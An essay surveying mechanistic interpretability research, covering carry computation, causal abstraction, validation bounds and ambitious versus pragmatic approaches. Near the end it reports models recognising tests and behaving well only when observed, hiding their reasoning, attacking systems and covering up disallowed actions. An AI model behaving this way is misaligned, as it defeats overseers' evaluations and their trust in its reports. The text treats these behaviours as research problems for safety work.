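According to Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, the carry may start out as a continuous quantity. They gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers and studied the activations behind each digit. If r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on, they define the carry potential as

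Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is therefore 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds it down. An error of 0.05 doesn't change the carry when Φ is 1.51, but can turn a carry of 1 into 2 when Φ is 1.98. Consistent with this, the model's mistakes were concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number. The activations also varied smoothly with Φ. However, this evidence comes mainly from probes and maps of the last layer, so it doesn't establish that the model computes its digits from Φ.

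Other attempts to find a carry have had mixed results. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), interventions on a learned carry subspace didn't support a simple causal account, though the researchers warn that the information might still be present. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained to multiply, with a space before each digit of the answer, stored an explicit carry at those spaces. Transformers can therefore learn a carry, but the paper argues that the training data of large language models never required them to learn one systematically. When Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to add binary numbers, none worked on longer inputs, and the translation into RASP failed.

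### Different programs for different inputs

If no program fits every input, several programs might each fit some of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested this idea on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10 without mistakes.

DAS was used to look for intermediate values such as x + y in each layer. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate. By layer 11, only the complete sum fitted. Between those layers, the IIA for partial sums changed gradually, so the network didn't finish one addition and then start the next. Of the partial sums, x + y fitted best, probably because the model reads from left to right.

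A combined model assigns each input to one of several programs. For instance, it might add x and y first when x is at most 3, and y and z first when x is 4, 5 or 6. It can leave the remaining inputs to a trivial program whose only variable is the final answer. The trivial program always fits, because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a hypothesis by its coverage (they call it strength) as well as by its fidelity:

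coverage = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial program / all inputs)

To build a combined model, they test every program on swaps between every pair of inputs. For each program, they start with the inputs on which it does best and add more until its IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its program, then repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs.

In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations of programs covered more inputs than single programs when the threshold was 90% or higher. The gain was clearer in a second task, where GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". This task had 64 possible inputs, and the table shows the coverage in layer 10.

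| Required IIA | Single programs | Combined programs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | at most about 50% | 75% for one combination, 88% for another |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 80%, every program covers every input, so the test can no longer distinguish between the programs. This threshold is also lenient for a task with only two possible answers, because random answers would agree about half the time.

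Higher coverage at full fidelity makes the program longer, because it needs a rule for choosing which steps to run. The search returns lists of inputs that may have no simple description. Li and colleagues also sorted inputs by which swaps succeeded, but they could describe their two groups by whether "o1 and o2" was true, and this led them to a missing variable. Without such a description, covering 75% of 64 inputs means listing 48 cases. A program that lists every case would have perfect coverage and could fit perfectly, but it would be no easier to read than a table of the network's behaviour.

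### A long program or the wrong variables

These results could mean that the models run programs, but long ones. Each neuron that Nikankin and colleagues studied could become a line such as "if the sum is between 90 and 99, add 0.3 to the score of each answer in that range", and the last line would choose the answer with the highest score. Such a program could match the network under every intervention and still fail the standard because nobody could read it. It would need to be shortened, perhaps by grouping neurons with the same period.

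Another interpretation is that the variables are wrong, so adding lines to the program won't help. A carry of 1 covers both Φ = 1.51 and Φ = 1.98. If the model makes more mistakes at 1.98, the two values have different effects later on, and merging them is the same kind of error that produced program A for the larger of two numbers. But a program can store Φ itself, just as program B stored a distance, so this objection applies only to discrete variables. Overlap is harder to deal with. Nikankin and colleagues matched some neurons to several rules, whereas an alignment map has to give each variable its own part of the activations, at least after a rotation or another change of coordinates.

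We could test whether the carry is discrete by swapping activations. Suppose we find the activations that hold this information and copy them from a sum with Φ = 1.51 into one with Φ = 1.98. The correct carry is 1 in both, so the swap should change nothing if the carry is discrete. If the model instead rounds a noisy estimate of Φ, it should make fewer mistakes after the swap.

We can also distinguish an exact procedure from a mixture of cues by comparing their predictions on questions where the right answer is right by only a small margin. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" An exact program would convert both lengths to the same unit, while a program based on cues would weigh the larger number, which favours 110 cm, against the larger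 unit, which favours 1.2 m.

When Qwen3-4B-Base, the version without instruction training, compared metric lengths, the true difference on a logarithmic scale explained 69% of the variation in its preferences, and the two cues explained 82%. When the lengths were nearly equal, the true difference explained only 2% and the cues 76%. Intervening on the activations for these cues also shifted the answers more effectively than intervening on the converted lengths. But Sasaki and colleagues caution that their methods don't identify a unique algorithm, and that a model may use both kinds of computation.

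For addition, researchers could replace neurons with written rules, a few at a time, and measure fidelity on numbers they hadn't used to write the rules. If fifty rules gave the right results for nearly all sums and swaps, the long program would have a readable core. If each further gain in fidelity required exceptions for particular sums, the program would be approaching a table of all 10,000 answers.

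## Why a validated program is ranked above other explanations, and who disagrees

A table of 10,000 answers could predict all of a model's sums without explaining how it adds. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects understanding with compression. Someone who understands a set of observations has a shorter description from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. Compression isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations that people can follow and that are detailed enough to run, meaning "pseudocode that we could imagine formalising such that it would compile". Bereska and Gavves also mention pseudocode as a possible end point.

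Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of explanation causal-mechanistic, because it follows a process from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation between temperature and ice cream sales doesn't qualify, and neither does the statement that the heart is for pumping blood, which gives only a purpose. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps match the network's steps. Bubble sort is behaviourally faithful to every network that sorts correctly, but few of those networks, if any, follow its steps.

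The argument for ranking a validated program above other explanations has roughly five premises:

1. The program predicts the network's outputs and the effects of changing its internal variables.
2. It predicts what the network will do on new inputs.
3. It identifies where to edit the network to change its behaviour.
4. Formal tools can check it.
5. Probes, feature labels and circuits each provide only part of this.

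Critics of the standard often accept the ranking and agree that such a program would be the best explanation if we had one. Some doubt that large models have programs short enough to read, and some think safety research doesn't need them.

### What the definition guarantees

Validation measures how well a program predicts the model's outputs and the effects of swaps, so a program that passes can predict both for the kinds of input and swap that researchers tested. Passing is weaker evidence that the program will succeed on new inputs, because a researcher who tries enough programs and alignment maps will eventually find a bad combination that passes by luck.

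A standard calculation from learning theory puts a limit on this luck. Suppose a bad combination fails on at least a share ε of swaps, so it passes n random tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If k bits are enough to write down the program and the map, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations, and the chance that any bad one passes is at most

2ᵏ × (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1%, a program of 200 characters (1,600 bits) would need about 111,000 tests without a failure to bring this chance below 1%. The map also adds bits. Specifying a single direction in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, adds 65,536 bits and raises the requirement to about 4.6 million tests. If the program and the map are fixed first and then tested on fresh swaps, 459 successes in a row are enough.

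These figures apply only to new inputs that resemble the tested ones, and Somani's solver found a mismatch that none of the examples in the data had revealed. Readability helps most with unfamiliar inputs. For example, by reading their list-closing circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause errors in it.

Using the program to edit the network goes further beyond what the tests cover. In the program for nested brackets, changing one number from 4 to 3 would limit nesting to three levels. Making the corresponding change in the network means changing its weights, but interchange interventions change only activations. A good match therefore suggests where to make the edit, but someone still has to make it and check what else changes. If the model has a second way to compute the answer, as Somani's did, the edit may have no effect.

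Formal tools can prove a program correct, but the proof applies to the network only on inputs where the two agree. If they disagree on a share δ of inputs, the network is wrong on at most that share. This may be good enough for ordinary use, but it is less reassuring when an attacker can search for the inputs where they disagree.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and copying in activations from another input must be able to make the model process an input that lacks the property as if it had it. A probe tests the first condition, ablation the second and an interchange intervention the third. Researchers could confirm all three and still not know what the network does next with the property, which a program would specify.

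Their own definition of explanatory faithfulness is less strict than the standard in one way. It compares intermediate values on ordinary inputs, so it can't distinguish a variable that the network uses from an exact copy that the network ignores. They also assume that a network has only one internal explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of interpretations Méloux and colleagues found for one small network.

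The comparison with probes and labels is fair only when the explanations cover the same behaviour. A validated program for closing quotation marks covers one narrow task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They come with no program, but they would be more useful than the quotation-mark program to someone monitoring a chatbot today. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose, since a rough one may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee its behaviour. The ranking is therefore convincing for a given behaviour and set of inputs, but it doesn't show that a program is always the most useful explanation to look for.

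### Whether large models have readable programs

A program is readable only if people can understand its concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for those that a model relies on but people can't grasp, even with good explanations and tools. Explanatory Optimism is their name for the hope that people could understand everything important about how a model behaves (the strong form) or most of it (the weak form). They think the field can succeed only if some version of this is true, but they leave the arguments for and against it to future work.

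Translating a model into discrete steps may also lose the continuous geometry it computes with. Suppose a model stores a number's last digit as an angle, with 36° per digit, and represents two numbers ending in 5 by angles of 171° instead of 180°. Adding them gives 342°, halfway between 9 (324°) and 0 (360°). A program that first rounds each angle to a digit computes 5 + 5 and answers 0, while one that keeps the angles predicts that 9 and 0 will get similar scores.

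Continuous variables would answer this objection, as with the carry in long sums, but they can make a program harder to read. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study at Anthropic, found geometric structure underlying a model's mechanism for a counting task. A program for that mechanism might need variables that are positions on a curve instead of the simple counter a programmer would expect.

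Even if a readable program exists, finding it may take too long. GPT-2's 144 attention heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, so nobody can test them all. Shortcuts can miss the smallest circuit, as a tiny example shows. Suppose a network answers "yes" when at least one of three neurons is active:

| Neuron | Inputs on which it is active |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6 |
| R | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

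P and Q are enough to keep the answer at "yes" on all six inputs. A search that adds the most useful neuron first chooses R, and then still needs both P and Q. Finding the smallest circuit in networks like this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

Checking that a program and a network agree on every input can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a", so a network can encode any logical formula. Such a network matches a program that always returns 0 only if no assignment satisfies the formula. Checking this is easy when clauses have at most two literals, but NP-hard when they can have three.

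Both arguments are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. The standard also doesn't require finding the smallest circuit. Still, the arguments imply that no method will be fast for every possible network unless someone finds fast algorithms for NP-hard problems.

Leo Gao, first author of the sparse transformer work, is more hopeful in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A 2022 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and it didn't explain the MLPs. Gao reports that sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The next goal might be an interpretable version of GPT-1, and researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

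Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be sparse. Drori's results are another reason for caution, since a search can return a small, readable circuit that the full model doesn't use. Gao also writes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest available metrics, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress, but it means nobody has come close to full understanding by the strongest metrics.

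One reader replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail. The reader argued that asking for only one answer at a time doesn't help, because being certain of that answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This is a good objection to complete certainty about a whole model, but a program for a limited task can still be useful if researchers state which inputs it covers.

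Some recent work suggests that the variables, at least, may be easier to find than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things actually respond to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

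A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. If this is right, researchers could often use neurons directly instead of training another network to find features. But being able to describe each neuron doesn't guarantee a readable program. Nikankin and colleagues also found simple rules for individual neurons, but thousands of those rules did not add up to a short program for arithmetic.

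### Whether safety research needs them

Barez and colleagues treat ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of six orientations in the field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of the pragmatic orientation, and it explains why their team at Google DeepMind stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team's priority is that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well, and they want their research to be useful within about ten years. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems with future ones.

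Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests and behaving well during them. Researchers at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a direction for recognizing tests. When they subtracted it from the activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had no program for how the model recognizes a test, and the simple direction worked better than sparse autoencoders.

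Nanda and colleagues also criticize how they measured their own earlier work. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how closely they reconstructed activations, but it was unclear how much reducing the error mattered when it was still not zero. One could also ask how much it matters to raise a program's IIA from 0.85 to 0.90. A better measure might be whether the program helps someone predict a failure or find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Nanda and colleagues count both as proxy tasks.

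They consider ambitious work one bet among several, but say that complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. The obstacles they mention include the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, the tendency of models to compensate when researchers remove a component, and long interactions in which models use tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the related concern that an explanation of a model may not explain a system built around it. Even a perfect program for one model might not predict what a group of agents will do together.

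Gao's reply compares understanding a model to using a debugger. A programmer who looks for faults by printing a few values at a time can spend many runs on a wrong assumption. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program while it runs, which may expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this would matter most when a model's outward behaviour can't show which hypothesis is right, for example about whether the model is scheming.

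A validated program would have helped in the Sonnet audit. Subtracting a direction might raise misaligned behaviour by making the model less aware that it is being tested, or through some side effect. Nanda and colleagues themselves call telling these apart a core difficulty. A program that described how the model used its awareness could have predicted which answers should change and which should stay the same, but none existed, and the audit had to proceed without one.

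Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to it. If they know why a safety method works, they are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Another reader of Gao's post adds that using a warning signal to improve models rewards them for hiding whatever triggers it. Deeper understanding might let researchers correct the underlying problem instead. These are reasons to continue ambitious work, but they depend on that work succeeding in time.

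One reader of the DeepMind team's post objected that demanding a visible payoff discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples of practical benefits from studying mechanisms. The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model, and causal abstraction improved steering methods, both without requiring a complete program for a large model.

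### Debugging without one program

Debuggability is a rival aim that lies between these positions. Suppose a model sometimes produces a forbidden word. An engineer would first find the mechanism responsible and look for inputs on which the word appears without that mechanism. The engineer would then change the mechanism, check for side effects, and use a solver to certify that the word can't appear on any input in a stated set.

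Researchers could build up a collection of verified descriptions, each for one part of a model and one set of inputs. This doesn't require one program for the whole model, or even a unique explanation of the fault. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular routines use memory safely, even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash. Each description would still need stronger evidence than the sampled tests in most of the earlier cases, because it has to hold for every input in its set.

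The network that returns the larger of two numbers shows how the two aims can come apart. When x1 is at least as large as x2, neuron Y2 is 0 and the output simplifies to

((x1 − x2) + 0 + (x1 + x2)) / 2 = x1

When x1 is smaller, the output is x2. A solver could certify both descriptions, and together they make up program A, which failed when researchers swapped its branch variable. Program A is good enough for someone who needs a guarantee about ordinary inputs, but not for someone who plans to change the hidden neurons. A certificate therefore has to specify which inputs and which internal changes it covers.

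Certification is also far from covering the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Somani's proof covered only the choice between two quotation marks on a fixed set of prompts. A proof that a model never helps with a cyberattack would have to cover a set of inputs that is much larger and harder to define.

### Where the laboratories put their effort

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team still does basic science, but it now gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

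Interpretability is becoming more urgent, partly because researchers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so investigators need to find out what caused such behaviour. This urgency doesn't imply that a validated program would be a worse explanation than the methods now in use.

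*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the methods that Anthropic has used in audits. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

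The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. In principle, the two models could converge on wording that works for reconstruction but misleads a human reader, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Even an accurate description would cover only the model's state at one point. It could show that the model suspects it is being tested, but not the steps by which that suspicion changes its answer.

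OpenAI's direction is less clear. Gao says the case for ambitious interpretability is a personal opinion, not necessarily the view of OpenAI's whole interpretability team. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.
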